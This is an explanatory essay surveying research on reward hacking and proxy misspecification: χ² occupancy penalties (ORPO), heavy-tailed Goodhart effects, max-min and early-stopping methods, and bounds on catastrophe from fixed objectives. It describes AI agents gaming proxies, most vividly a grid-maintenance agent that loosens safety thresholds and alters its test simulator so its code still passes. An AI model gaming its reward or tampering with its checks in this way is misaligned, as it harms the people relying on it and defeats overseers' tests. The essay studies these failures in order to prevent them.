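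χ² is easiest to judge for a policy that visits only some of the situations the reference policy visits, in the same relative proportions. If the reference policy spent a share p of its time in those situations, χ² is 1/p − 1. For example, χ² is 1.25 if they made up 44 percent of the reference policy's time, and 20 if they made up just under 5 percent.

### Which divergence to penalise

The bound suggests maximising the proxy return minus a multiple of the square root of the χ² divergence, with a smaller multiple when the correlation r is higher. Laidlaw and colleagues do this with an algorithm they call Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO). Computing the divergence directly is infeasible in a large environment, so ORPO trains a second network to distinguish the new policy's states and actions from the reference policy's, and estimates the divergence from that network's output.

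Developers who train language models on human comparisons already use a similar penalty. At each step, they penalise the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two policies' action probabilities. ORPO's penalty differs in two ways.

One change is to compare the states the policies reach as well as the actions they take, because small differences in action can add up. In the glucose simulator described below, a policy that gives slightly less insulin each time can take the patient's blood sugar far outside the healthy range.

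Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, of the penalties based on how far a policy's actions diverge from the reference policy's, almost none can guarantee an improvement, however the designer scales them. In their proof, an agent almost always starts in one state and has a small probability of leaving it for good at each step. Suppose the discount factor is 0.99 and the reference policy leaves with a probability of 1 percent. A policy that leaves with a probability of 2 percent has a KL divergence of only 0.004 per step, yet the share of time it spends in the first state falls from a half to a third. If the proxy rewards leaving and the true reward punishes it, this change lowers the true reward but adds very little to the penalty.

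The other change is to replace KL with χ². Both are averages over the new policy's behaviour. KL averages the logarithm of the ratio between how often the new policy and the reference policy visit a state and action, while χ² averages the ratio minus 1. When the ratio is 1,000, the KL term is about 7 and the χ² term is 999.

For a chatbot that answers one prompt at a time, only the second change matters. Its answer is its entire behaviour, so divergence in actions and divergence in occupancy are the same. The researchers expect the two divergences to differ as developers train language models over long conversations and with tools.

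They tested the penalties in five environments:

- Traffic: the highway merge, with average speed in the proxy.
- Pandemic: a policy sets lockdown rules. The proxy leaves out their political cost.
- Glucose: a policy gives insulin to simulated patients with type 1 diabetes. The true reward measures health, and the proxy puts the cost of insulin first.
- Chatbot: a small reward model is the proxy, and a larger one stands in for the true reward.
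- Tomatoes: a robot waters plants in a small grid. The proxy also pays it for standing in a sprinkler, from where every plant looks watered.

The table gives the median true return over five training runs. Higher is better throughout, and each penalty has its best-performing strength.

| Environment | Reference policy | Proxy, no penalty | KL on actions | χ² on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
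|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2,280 | −57,380 | −1,330 | −1,150 | −930 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72,600 | −599,000 | −73,400 | −47,600 | −43,400 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Optimising any of the proxies without a penalty led to reward hacking. The occupancy penalty beat the reference policy in every case, while the KL penalty on actions made almost no difference to the pandemic results and slightly worsened the glucose results. The gap between the penalties was much smaller for the chatbot, and smaller than the variation between KL runs. The researchers did not train a chatbot on the "true" reward because enough optimisation led to hacking of that reward too.

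These figures overstate how well all the penalties would work in practice, because choosing the best strength required the true return, which a real designer cannot see. The occupancy penalty in the table covers states and actions together. With a penalty on states alone, the traffic result was −2,180, worse than with either penalty on actions.

### Rare but enormous errors

The chatbot results leave open whether KL is good enough for language models. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the answer depends on how often the proxy makes extreme errors. (Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target.) The paper writes the proxy as the true reward plus an error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a large value t shrinks more slowly than any exponential, for example as 1/t³.

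If the error is heavy-tailed enough to make the proxy heavy-tailed, some policies achieve arbitrarily high proxy reward with arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting model. They behave normally nearly all the time and very occasionally produce an output with an enormous score. Suppose the starting model has a 1/t³ chance of producing an output that scores above t, and a new policy raises this chance to 10/t. This adds at least about 10 to the average score, whatever t is.

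| Score threshold t | Chance under new policy | KL divergence | χ² divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.15 | 100,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0003 | 100,000,000 |

The true reward hardly changes, provided it is not heavy-tailed itself, because the policy almost always acts like the starting model. A KL penalty therefore does not rule out this kind of hacking. A χ² penalty does rule it out in this example, because the χ² divergence grows as the trick becomes rarer. More generally, a proxy gain of E standard deviations requires a χ² divergence of at least E², by the inequality behind the bound above. This assumes the proxy has finite variance, which some heavy-tailed distributions lack.

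The result is much more reassuring when the error is light-tailed. If the error is also independent of the true reward, and the true reward is light-tailed and has no upper limit, then gradually relaxing the KL penalty raises the true reward without limit.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open-source reward models. Scores for 16,000 chatbot responses followed a roughly normal distribution, which is light-tailed. They also searched for strings with unusually high scores. Producing the highest-scoring string 1 percent of the time would have raised the average score by about 0.02 at a KL divergence of 13, a very small gain for that much divergence.

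So the danger did not appear in these models. The researchers warn that later sources of reward may have heavier tails, and they doubt that errors are independent of quality. They also note that their theorem shows only that the bad policies exist, not whether training finds them. Capping the reward removes the problem.

### Planning for the worst correlated reward

ORPO subtracts a penalty from one fixed proxy. Liu and colleagues instead consider every reward function whose correlation with the proxy is r, and look for the policy with the highest worst-case return across them. They use the reference policy as the baseline. Inverse reward design plans cautiously in the same way, but over a different set of candidate reward functions.

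The worst reward for a given policy has an exact formula, so the program doesn't need to search for it. It is low wherever the new policy spends much more time than the reference policy did, except where the proxy vouches for the change. With E and χ² as before, the guaranteed gain in true return is

r·E − √(1 − r²)·√(χ² − E²).

The main difference from ORPO is the −E² under the root. Earning any proxy return requires some change in behaviour, and this formula does not penalise the change that is required. Some reward in the set attains the formula exactly, so no better guarantee is possible from r alone. The table compares the two bounds for r = 0.8.

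| Proxy gain E | χ² | Guaranteed true gain, ORPO's bound | Guaranteed true gain, max-min |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 0.41 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 20 | −0.85 | −0.8 |

A cautious designer would pick the first policy. The second scores twice as high on the proxy, but it differs so much from familiar behaviour that the true return may have fallen.

The set of all rewards that correlate with the proxy includes some that no person could hold. Liu and colleagues therefore also tried a variant in which the true reward must be a linear combination of known features, with no negative weights. This shrinks the set, and the designer can see from the worst-case weights which features the policy might be exploiting.

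They used the same five environments and compared their methods with ORPO. The first four columns of numbers give the true return. The last two give the worst-case gain over the reference policy, in standard deviations of the true reward.

| Environment | Reference | ORPO | Max-min | Linear max-min | Worst case, ORPO | Worst case, max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −750 | −675 | −19,600 | −268 |
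| Pandemic | −12.01 | −12.84 | −11.01 | −9.90 | −5,310,000 | −63 |
| Glucose | −79,700 | −49,700 | −48,200 | – | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Chatbot | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 | – | −1.84 | −0.10 |
| Tomatoes | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 | – | −1.51 | −1.37 |

Max-min had better worst-case performance in all five environments. ORPO had the higher true return in three, though its designers tune it on the true return, which gives it an advantage on that measure. In the pandemic environment, ORPO's true return fell below the reference policy's, which counts as reward hacking under ORPO's own definition.

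However, every worst-case figure for max-min is negative. The reference policy's worst-case gain is zero because it changes nothing, so keeping it would have been better in every environment by the measure that max-min optimises. The trained policies did improve the true return in these tests, but without a guarantee that they would.

The linear variant came closer to a guarantee. Under the worst weighting of the proxy's own features, it gained 0.20 in the traffic environment and 0.65 in the pandemic environment, while ordinary max-min lost 0.06 and 1.11. When Liu and colleagues let the worst-case reward use the true reward's features, including one that the proxy lacked, the linear variant lost 0.12 and 0.17. Ordinary max-min's results stayed the same because it does not use the list of features.

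The chatbot experiment also included an ensemble, which combines the scores of several reward models in the hope that their errors differ. It raised the true return only from 15.97 to 16.12, compared with 16.32 for max-min and 16.51 for ORPO. The order was reversed on the proxy, with the ensemble highest and ORPO lowest. An ensemble can still be used with a penalty, with the ensemble's combined score as the proxy.

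### Stopping early

A designer can also optimise the plain proxy and stop before further optimisation does harm. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on imperfect proxies in thousands of small, randomly generated environments. In 19.3 percent of experiments, the true return rose at first and then fell as optimisation continued. That figure depends on how they generated the rewards, so it isn't an estimate of how often this happens in practice.

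They explain the fall geometrically. The occupancy measures of all possible policies form a solid with flat faces, and each reward function corresponds to a fixed direction. Training starts inside the solid and moves in the proxy's direction. If the angle between the proxy and true reward directions is less than 90 degrees, the true return rises too. When the path hits a face, it has to turn and run along the surface, and this turn, like any later one, may lead it away from the true reward.

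This suggests a stopping rule for a designer who knows that the angle is at most θ. At each step, the designer divides the gain in proxy return per unit of change in the occupancy measure by the largest such gain possible in any direction. Training stops once this ratio falls below sin θ, because the next step would then lower the return under some reward within θ of the proxy. If θ is 37 degrees, training continues as long as each step achieves at least 60 percent of the largest possible gain.

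In the experiments, the rule prevented every fall in true return. It also lost 10 to 44 percent of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because it stops training when continuing would lower the return under any candidate reward, even if it would raise the return under most of them. If the true angle is larger than θ, the policy may be as bad as one from unrestricted training. Karwowski and colleagues recommend the rule when avoiding a fall in true return is essential.

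### What the designer has to know

The max-min guarantee requires a value for r, which nobody can calculate without the true reward. Liu and colleagues suggest having experts label a sample of the reference policy's behaviour and computing the correlation. With 100 independent labels and a sample correlation of 0.8, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.72 to 0.86. Planning with the lower figure reduces the guarantee in the first example above modestly, from 0.5 to 0.37. But the experts must judge the true reward, because the estimate will be too high if they share the proxy's mistakes.

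They had no such labels in their experiments, so they trained with several values of r and kept the one whose policy had the best worst-case performance. The choice of r greatly affected the true return. In the traffic environment, the true return was −733 with r = 0.4 and −1,323 with r = 0.6, the latter well below that of the reference policy. Of the 36 policies they report (nine settings in each of four environments), 23 had a lower true return than the reference policy.

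Setting r too low should only make a policy overly cautious, because the reference policy is always available. Many of the failures occurred at low values of r, so the training procedure is probably responsible for them too, along with the choice of r. One weak point is the network that estimates the divergence. When Liu and colleagues trained ORPO's version of this network more thoroughly, ORPO's traffic policy spent about half as much time in situations that the reference policy never visited.

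The most serious gap is in situations the reference policy never visits. A correlation measured under that policy contains no information about them, so the true reward there could be anything, and both bounds apply only to policies that also never visit them. For example, if the reference policy never encountered lava, a high r is no evidence about the true reward there. The problem is almost as serious in situations the reference policy rarely visits. With r = 0.8, in a state that takes up one ten-thousandth of the reference policy's time, the true reward could be about 60 standard deviations lower than the value predicted from the proxy.

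The worst-case figures for the tomato robot exclude unvisited situations. ORPO's policy spent 0.025 percent of its time in them and the max-min policy 0.001 percent. If the worst of them had a reward of −100,000, the worst case would fall from −1.51 to about −26.5 for ORPO, and from −1.37 to about −2.4 for max-min. In the pandemic and glucose environments, the network detected no unvisited situations, but the researchers suspect it may have missed some.

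Staying close to the reference policy also limits how much a learner can gain. Laidlaw and colleagues show that if the reference policy is nearly optimal, a policy with a positive guarantee is nearly optimal too. If the reference policy is poor, the guarantee is only that the new policy improves on it. For any r, they also construct environments in which some policy beats the reference policy under both the proxy and true rewards, but no policy has a guaranteed gain.

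The paper's own results show how much the starting point matters. The χ² penalty on states and actions captured about 85 percent of the improvement from training on the true reward in the traffic and glucose tasks, but 11 percent in the pandemic task. To get the rest, a designer has to find a better reference policy or a better proxy.

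## When a fixed objective leads to catastrophe

A policy that stays close to familiar behaviour can do only limited harm, because people already know roughly what it leads to. A more capable agent can find plans unlike anything its designer has seen. Theorists have worked out two sets of conditions under which such an agent will leave people worse off than if they had never switched it on.

### A proxy that leaves something out

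*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a designer who cannot list everything people care about. A state of the world, s, consists of L attributes, and the true reward U(s) rises with each of them. Resources are limited, so a state is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C also rises with each attribute. Each attribute has a minimum value. The robot's proxy reward depends on only some of the attributes, and the robot gradually changes the world until the proxy is as high as possible.

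Their example is a system that ranks posts on a website. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the true reward is the sum of the four. Users have limited attention, so the squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. Well-being is very hard to measure, and the designers put only revenue and engagement in the proxy. Suppose the old ranking scored 1 each on revenue and engagement and 7 each on diversity and well-being, and the new system raises revenue and engagement together.

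| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The system does good at first, because revenue and engagement start so low that a little attention improves them a lot. After they reach 5, the loss of diversity and well-being outweighs each further gain.

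The final loss is small because no attribute can fall below zero. If the proxy had also included diversity, the system would have ended with a true reward of 17.3, which is better than the start. The loss can be unlimited only if an omitted attribute can fall far enough and, for every level u, the set of possible states with a true reward of at least u is compact. Compact here means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than u. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this second condition is necessary and sufficient for every incomplete proxy to cause arbitrarily large losses once the attributes' lower limit is low enough.

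Diminishing returns are one way to meet the condition. Suppose that raising one attribute by 1 always lowers another by 1, and that a score of x on any attribute is worth 1 − e^(−x). All four attributes start at 0. The system lowers diversity and well-being to their floors and splits the gains between revenue and engagement, which can never be worth more than 1 each. The true reward ends at −2.2 if the floor is −1, at −293 if it is −5, and at about −44,000 if it is −10.

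The result holds whatever method the robot uses to optimise, but only if the attributes compete for resources. If the robot could not trade well-being for revenue, leaving well-being out of the proxy would do no harm.

### Limiting impact and updating the objective

One way to avoid catastrophe is to make the robot hold every omitted attribute at its starting value. The designer can then write a proxy that equals the true reward in every state the robot may reach. In the first ranking example, however, diversity and well-being already use 98 of the 100 units of attention. The remaining 2 allow no improvement on the starting scores, so the system is safe but does nothing. The robot must also avoid affecting attributes that nobody has listed, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect to remain hard.

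The other way to avoid catastrophe is to let people replace the proxy at regular intervals or switch the robot off. This doesn't help if the robot might destroy a great deal of well-being for a tiny gain in revenue, because the only safe choice is then to switch it off immediately. The researchers therefore assume that the robot is efficient, meaning that it sacrifices an attribute the proxy omits only as much as its gains require.

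With an efficient robot, the designer should base the proxy on the attributes with the highest sensitivity, meaning the extra true reward per unit of resources spent on them. In the ranking example, an attribute with score x has sensitivity 1/(2x). Revenue and engagement start with a sensitivity of 0.5 and the other two with about 0.07, so the first proxy should use revenue and engagement. The designer has to stop the system when all four scores reach 5. If she checks too rarely, the system will pass that point before she looks, so the guarantee also requires the robot to change the world slowly compared with how fast people can react.

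Updating alone does not always lead to the best state. If the proxy can include only two attributes and the three most sensitive ones are tied, no choice guarantees an improvement. Combining the two escapes solves this. At each step, the proxy includes the most sensitive attribute and the least sensitive one, and the robot keeps the rest fixed. From the starting ranking, trading diversity for revenue brings both to 5 and the true reward to 18. Trading well-being for engagement then raises the true reward to 20, the maximum. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this procedure always converges to the best state if U is concave and C is convex. The designer needs to know which attributes matter most at each moment, and the robot must not interfere with her updates.

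### Worse than an agent that knows nothing

A proxy might include every attribute and still give many outcomes the wrong value. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much information a designer would have to give an agent to avoid disaster in that case. They consider objectives that score outcomes regardless of how the agent brought them about.

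They define catastrophe by comparison with two kinds of ignorance. An uninformed policy is one chosen without information about the environment or the true reward. For example, a humanoid robot running an untrained neural network will fall over and lie on the floor. This achieves nothing but also leaves everything else as it was. The contemporary value, V₀, is the highest expected true reward that an uninformed policy can achieve.

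An uninformed reward function is also chosen without any such information, but the agent that optimises it knows the environment perfectly. Suppose an untrained network assigns rewards to camera images, and a superintelligent robot does everything in its power to rearrange the world to produce the image with the highest reward. The result would probably be nothing like a world people could live in. The primordial value, V̄, is the expected true reward from optimising the best uninformed reward function, and σ̄ is the standard deviation of that reward.

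True rewards lie between −1 and 1. Marklund and colleagues have in mind cases where V̄ and σ̄ are close to zero and V₀ is well above it. They call an expected true reward catastrophic if it is below a threshold V†, which can be anywhere between V̄ + σ̄/2 and V₀. A catastrophic result need not be the worst possible one, since an agent that deliberately minimised the true reward would usually do more damage.

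### How much the designer has to convey

Theorem 1 gives the least information about the true reward r* that a proxy r̂ must contain if an agent that fully optimises it is to stay at or above the threshold:

I(r*; r̂) ≥ (1/p) · KL(Bern(V†) ‖ Bern(V̄ + σ̄/2)).

The left side is the mutual information in bits, where one bit is the most a yes-or-no answer can convey. On the right, Bern(a) is a coin that comes up heads with probability a, and KL(Bern(a) ‖ Bern(b)) = a·log₂(a/b) + (1 − a)·log₂((1 − a)/(1 − b)). An outcome's attainability is the highest probability with which an agent that knows the environment could produce it, averaged over the environments the agent might face. The highest attainability of any outcome is p.

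If V† is 0.5 and V̄ + σ̄/2 is 0.01, the KL term is 2.33 bits. With p = 0.001, the proxy must carry at least 2,330 bits.

A simplified case shows where the two factors come from. Every outcome is either safe, with value 1, or unsafe, with value 0, and 1 percent of outcomes are safe. The outcomes are divided at random into 1,000 groups. The agent will be able to reach only one group, and the designer doesn't know which. The agent will pick the outcome in that group with the highest proxy reward, so the designer has to make sure that the outcome with the highest proxy reward is safe in every group. Knowing which outcomes are safe in one group doesn't help with the others. Without any information, the outcome with the highest proxy reward in each group has a 1 percent chance of being safe. Raising that chance to 50 percent takes at least 2.33 bits of information per group.

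| Bits the proxy carries about the true reward | Highest possible chance of a safe outcome |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 100 | 7% |
| 1,000 | 28% |
| 2,330 | 50% |
| 5,510 | 90% |

In this simplified case, the share of policies that are safe can be much larger than the share of outcomes that are safe, because many policies may lead to the same few safe outcomes, just as most untrained networks leave the robot on the floor. If 60 percent of policies are safe, an agent that picks one at random has a 60 percent chance of a safe outcome. A designer would have to convey at least 3,020 bits before an agent that optimises the proxy could match that chance.

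None of these numbers is large. 2,330 bits is the size of a short paragraph of plain text. The theorem becomes alarming only when p is tiny. If p is one in a billion, the same calculation gives 2.33 billion bits, and a designer who relied on comparisons alone would need at least 2.33 billion comparisons.

Marklund and colleagues argue that p is tiny, using the example of an agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. An outcome here is the full record of what the agent will observe, including requests, incoming data and test logs. They suggest that specifying one such record might take terabytes, and that the designer would need to specify millions or billions of alternatives, since the agent almost certainly couldn't bring about any given one. The terabyte figure seems too high for the purpose. By their own formula, the number of bits needed depends on how rare safe outcomes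 are, and if one future in a million were safe, picking one out would take only 20 bits.

Marklund and colleagues also describe how such an agent might fail. Its proxy counts power cuts and checks whether the code passes periodic tests in a simulator. Most power cuts happen because a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, which shuts down part of the grid. The agent therefore loosens the thresholds, then alters the simulator so the code still passes. Nobody notices until a catastrophic blackout. A designer who foresaw this could easily rule it out, but they think there are too many possible failures to list in advance.

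### Preferences with structure

In Theorem 1, the true reward of each outcome is drawn independently at random. No general rule could help the agent, because it learns nothing about other outcomes from knowing that one is terrible. Real preferences follow patterns. Someone who objects to a blackout on Monday will also object to one on Tuesday, and a rule against disabling safety equipment covers many failures that nobody has listed.

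Theorem 2 covers the case where the designer and agent know in advance that outcomes fall into classes, and every outcome in a class has the same true reward. The rewards of different classes are still independent. The same bound applies, except that p is the attainability of the most attainable class.

Marklund and colleagues doubt that this makes the designer's job manageable. They consider an environment without randomness and assume that if an agent can reach one outcome in a class of similar outcomes, it can reach all of them. A class is then no easier to reach than a single outcome, and p stays the same.

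This is the weakest step in their argument. A full record of the grid agent's future includes the exact wording of every request that people will send it. Any particular record is almost impossible to attain, mainly because the agent cannot control details like these. The grid's owners don't care about such details, so two records that differ only in wording belong in the same class, but usually at most one will be attainable. If we change the assumption to reflect this, the bound can fall sharply. Suppose each class has 1,000 outcomes and each outcome has a one in 1,000 chance of being attainable, independently of the rest. About 63 percent of classes then contain at least one attainable outcome, and the bound falls from 2,330 bits to 3.7.

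The size of the bound therefore depends on how many separate judgements people's preferences contain, which nobody has measured. If the true reward were a weighted sum of 20 known features, and each weight could take one of 1,000 values, the designer could convey the function in 200 bits. But the number of judgements could be very large if a capable agent keeps finding new kinds of situation in which old rules give no guidance. No published reply to the 2026 paper appears to have examined this assumption.

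Structure makes the message shorter, but mistakes in the message can still do harm. In the ranking example, the true reward is a plain sum of four numbers, and leaving out two of them spoiled the result. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that a proxy that leaves nothing out can also do great damage if it gives even a little reward to something that is useful only as a step towards a goal.

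*Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025), a set of lecture notes, describes an example with three states. The agent spends most of its time in an ordinary state with a reward of 0. From there it can try to reach a middle state with a reward of −1, then move to a goal worth M and return to the ordinary state. Suppose M is 1,000 and each attempt to leave the ordinary state has a 1 percent chance of success. An agent that keeps repeating this cycle earns an average of about 9.8 per step.

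Now suppose the proxy is correct except that it gives 50 for the middle state, because that state leads to the goal. Repeating the cycle earns a proxy reward of about 10 per step, while staying in the middle state earns 50, so the agent stays there forever. Its true reward is then −1 per step, the lowest possible in this environment. Yet the two reward functions have a correlation of 0.999 under the policy that repeats the cycle.

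Human comparisons can easily produce this kind of error. A person who compares two short clips will tend to prefer the one that ends closer to the goal, even if neither reaches it. A learner that attributes the choice only to the reward collected within the clip will assign reward to getting closer in itself. Van Roy describes an agent that learned to play the video game Montezuma's Revenge from such comparisons and got stuck at the top of a ladder it had to climb on the way to a key. He suggests scoring each clip by the reward collected in it plus the value of the state where it ends, and learning the two separately.

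### Less capable agents

The two bounds apply to an agent that knows its environment and optimises the proxy completely. Marklund and colleagues also prove that a weaker agent can benefit from even a very crude proxy, a result they call Goldilocks' Law (Theorem 3 in the paper). Their agent chooses a probability distribution P over policies to maximise

λ × (expected proxy reward) − KL(P ‖ P₀),

where P₀ spreads its probability evenly over the best uninformed policies, and λ sets how hard the agent optimises. However few bits the designer can convey, some proxy and some λ above zero give an expected true reward higher than V₀. The only condition is that some of those uninformed policies sometimes turn out better than others.

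The proof uses a proxy that is nearly all noise, equal to η times the true reward plus a random error for each outcome. When λ is small, the gain is about λ·η times the variance in true reward among the policies in P₀. In the simplified case where 60 percent of policies are safe, that variance is 0.24, so if λ and η are both 0.1, the chance of a safe outcome rises from 60 percent to about 60.2 percent. As λ increases, the agent approaches full optimisation and its chance of a safe outcome eventually falls far below 60 percent, but the theorem doesn't identify the best λ.

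Keeping a language model close to a reference policy also limits optimisation. But the starting policies in the theorem are harmless because they contain no knowledge of the world, whereas a language model contains a great deal of knowledge before reward training. Developers therefore need another reason to think that staying close to the reference policy is safe.

It is also unclear how closely real systems fit the assumption of full optimisation. Developers usually stop training a model before deploying it, so the deployed model no longer changes. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that such a model isn't explicitly optimising anything, but they leave open whether it might act as though it were.

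A designer could also avoid the theorems by scoring actions instead of outcomes, for example by training the agent to imitate people. But an agent that only imitates people can't do what nobody knows how to do. A designer who wants a cure for cancer but doesn't know how to find one has to reward the outcome.

### Changing the objective during use

The remaining assumption is that the designer fixes the proxy before anyone knows what the agent will be able to do. This assumption accounts for the whole 1/p factor. In the simplified case, the designer had to provide for 1,000 groups of outcomes because any of them might be the attainable one. If she could wait until the agent had learned which group was attainable, she would have to provide only for that group, and the bound would fall from 2,330 bits to 2.33 bits.

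The strongest argument for updating an objective during use is that a fixed one can lead to catastrophe. Marklund and colleagues suggest three sources of new information: people can correct the agent as they watch it work, the agent can ask about outcomes it is unsure of, and it can learn about people's preferences from its surroundings. Van Roy gives the example of King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold. A genie that knew it might have misunderstood could have asked whether he meant his food too.

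The genie has to ask before the king touches anything, and it has to recognize that it should ask about food. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell can guarantee steady improvement only because their robot is slow and efficient and the person always knows which attributes currently matter most. Marklund and colleagues have no comparable guarantee and leave the question of when updating prevents a catastrophe to future work. The reduction from 2,330 bits to 2.33 also depends on the agent being able to show the designer what it can do, in a form she can judge, before it acts. The grid agent would have to tell the engineers that it was about to loosen the safety thresholds and alter the simulator.

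## Acting while candidate rewards disagree

An agent that can ask questions still has to act while it waits for an answer, and sometimes nobody answers. It therefore needs a rule for choosing actions while its candidate rewards disagree.

### Three rules and an unknown plant

While Alice is away, her gardening robot finds a large plant it can't identify spreading through her vegetable bed. The robot has inferred two equally likely reward functions from her past behaviour. Under one she cares about her vegetables, and under the other she cares about wild plants.

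| Action | Vegetable reward | Wild-plant reward | Average | Worst case | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dig it up | 100 | −70 | 15 | −70 | 70 |
| Trim it | 40 | −20 | 10 | −20 | 60 |
| Leave it | −10 | 0 | −5 | −10 | 110 |

A robot that maximises expected reward digs up the plant, and one that plans for the worst case leaves it. A third robot follows minimax regret, minimising its largest regret, and trims the plant. An action's regret under a candidate reward is how far it falls short of the best action under that candidate. Minimax regret has the advantage that its choice doesn't depend on where each reward function sets its zero, because adding 50 to every action's reward under one candidate leaves all the regrets unchanged.

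All three rules are sensitive to scale, however, even though scaling a reward function changes none of its preferences.

| Vegetable reward multiplied by | Expected reward | Worst case | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Leave | Leave | Leave |
| 1 | Dig | Leave | Trim |
| 10 | Dig | Trim | Dig |

The designer could rescale each candidate so that the worst available action scores 0 and the best scores 1. The robot then trims the plant under all three rules. But suppose the robot could also destroy the whole garden with weedkiller, which gets −900 under the vegetable reward and −70 under the other. With this option included in the rescaling, digging, trimming and leaving score 1, 0.94 and 0.89 under the vegetable reward. The robot now leaves the plant alone under all three rules, so adding an option that none of them selects has changed what it does.

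A learner that knows how reliably Alice chooses can infer a scale for the rewards from how often she makes mistakes. Otherwise, someone has to decide how much is at stake under each candidate reward. Liu and colleagues' max-min method, for example, uses each reward's spread under the reference policy for this.

### Discounting rewards in doubt

Another rule shrinks the value of an action when estimates of it disagree. In the main experiments of Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, the agent picks the action with the highest

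μ / (1 + m + h),

where μ is the average value that five estimators give the action, m is the standard deviation of their estimates, and h is the standard deviation of the rewards that three simulated annotators give it. If the garden robot used its two candidates as the estimators and had no annotators, it would trim the plant.

Singha tested the rule in grids where the goal gives a reward of 10 and each step subtracts 0.1. Trap cells give 4 per visit, although the true reward penalises them. The table shows results at the end of training, with a limit of 40 steps per episode.

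| Method | Trap visits per episode | Observed return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | 16.2 | 57.8 | −19.8 |
| Five estimators, no discounting | 14.5 | 42.1 | −27.7 |
| Discounting | About 0 | 9.1 | −4.0 |

The agent visited traps 4 times when discounting used only the estimators' disagreement, and 9 times when it used only the annotators' disagreement. In a larger grid with three traps, the full method made 274 trap visits over the last 100 episodes, 93.6 percent fewer than the about 4,290 made by a standard deep-learning agent.

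The test favoured the method because one simulated annotator was five times as noisy at traps as elsewhere, so disagreement marked the cells to avoid. Real annotators may agree about a trap, and then their scores give no warning. The true return was also still negative, at −4.0, which is what a robot would score if it wandered for all 40 steps without reaching the goal or a trap. Singha reports a gap of 3.2 between observed and true returns, but the returns in the table are 13.1 apart.

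The formula can also misrank harmful actions. An action worth −5 with no disagreement scores −5, while an action worth −10 with a total disagreement of 4 scores −2. The agent therefore prefers the second action, although it is both worse and less certain. Singha's proof that doubt lowers an action's score covers only actions with positive value.

### Pessimism with a mentor

A robot that always leaves the plant alone never finds out whether Alice would have wanted it gone. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that plans for the worst case but can learn such things by handing a decision to a mentor, who may be a person or a policy that the designers trust.

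Cohen and Hutter's agent is uncertain about which world-model is correct. A world-model takes the history so far and the next action, and gives probabilities for the next observation and the next reward. World-models can therefore disagree about reward. Two models may both predict a hole in the vegetable bed after the robot digs, but one predicts a high reward and the other a low one. The agent receives a reward after every action and updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. This differs greatly from inverse reward design, where the robot never observes the true reward. If the agent's rewards come from a proxy, it learns to predict the proxy.

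At each step, the agent does the following:

1. It takes the most probable world-models, in order, until their total probability exceeds β. Here β measures pessimism, not the reliability of someone's choices.
2. It finds the policy with the highest worst-case value among those models.
3. It draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random from its beliefs, and calculates how well that mentor would do in that world.
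4. It defers to the mentor if the result beats its own worst-case value by more than a random positive amount, or if its own worst-case value is zero. Otherwise it follows its own policy.

Suppose values run from 0 to 1 and the garden robot considers three models.

| World-model | Probability | Value of digging | Value of leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice wants vegetables | 60% | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Alice wants wild plants | 30% | 0.1 | 0.5 |
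| Digging ends all future reward | 10% | 0 | 0.4 |

With β at 0.5, the robot considers only the first model and plans to dig. With β at 0.8, it considers the first two and plans to leave the plant, because the worst-case value is 0.4 for leaving and 0.1 for digging. Suppose it then draws the first world-model and a mentor who digs. The mentor's value of 0.9 exceeds the robot's 0.4 by 0.5. If the random amount is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2, the robot defers with probability one quarter.

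Cohen and Hutter's main safety result concerns events that have never happened. For any such event in a broad class, the probability that the agent never causes it for the first time is at least

1 − (1 − β)/(c·w).

Here w is the agent's initial probability for the true world-model, and c compares this with its initial probability for a more pessimistic model, which matches the true one until the event happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Until the event happens, no observation can distinguish the two models, so their relative probability stays the same. If β is high enough, the pessimistic model remains among those the agent considers, and causing the event has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then does something else, or defers if every option has a worst-case value of zero.

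The designer doesn't have to describe the event or even think of it, and the reward doesn't have to be right. If the boat-racing agent in CoastRunners had worked this way, with a high enough β and a mentor who never set the boat on fire, it would probably never have started a fire, even though its reward was the game score.

The required pessimism can be extreme. If w is 0.01 and c is 0.001, the bound reaches 99 percent only when β is 0.9999999. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone for a while before the agent takes over, which would raise the probability of the true model. The result also applies to good events, so such an agent may never produce an unprecedented cure unless the mentor takes the decisive step.

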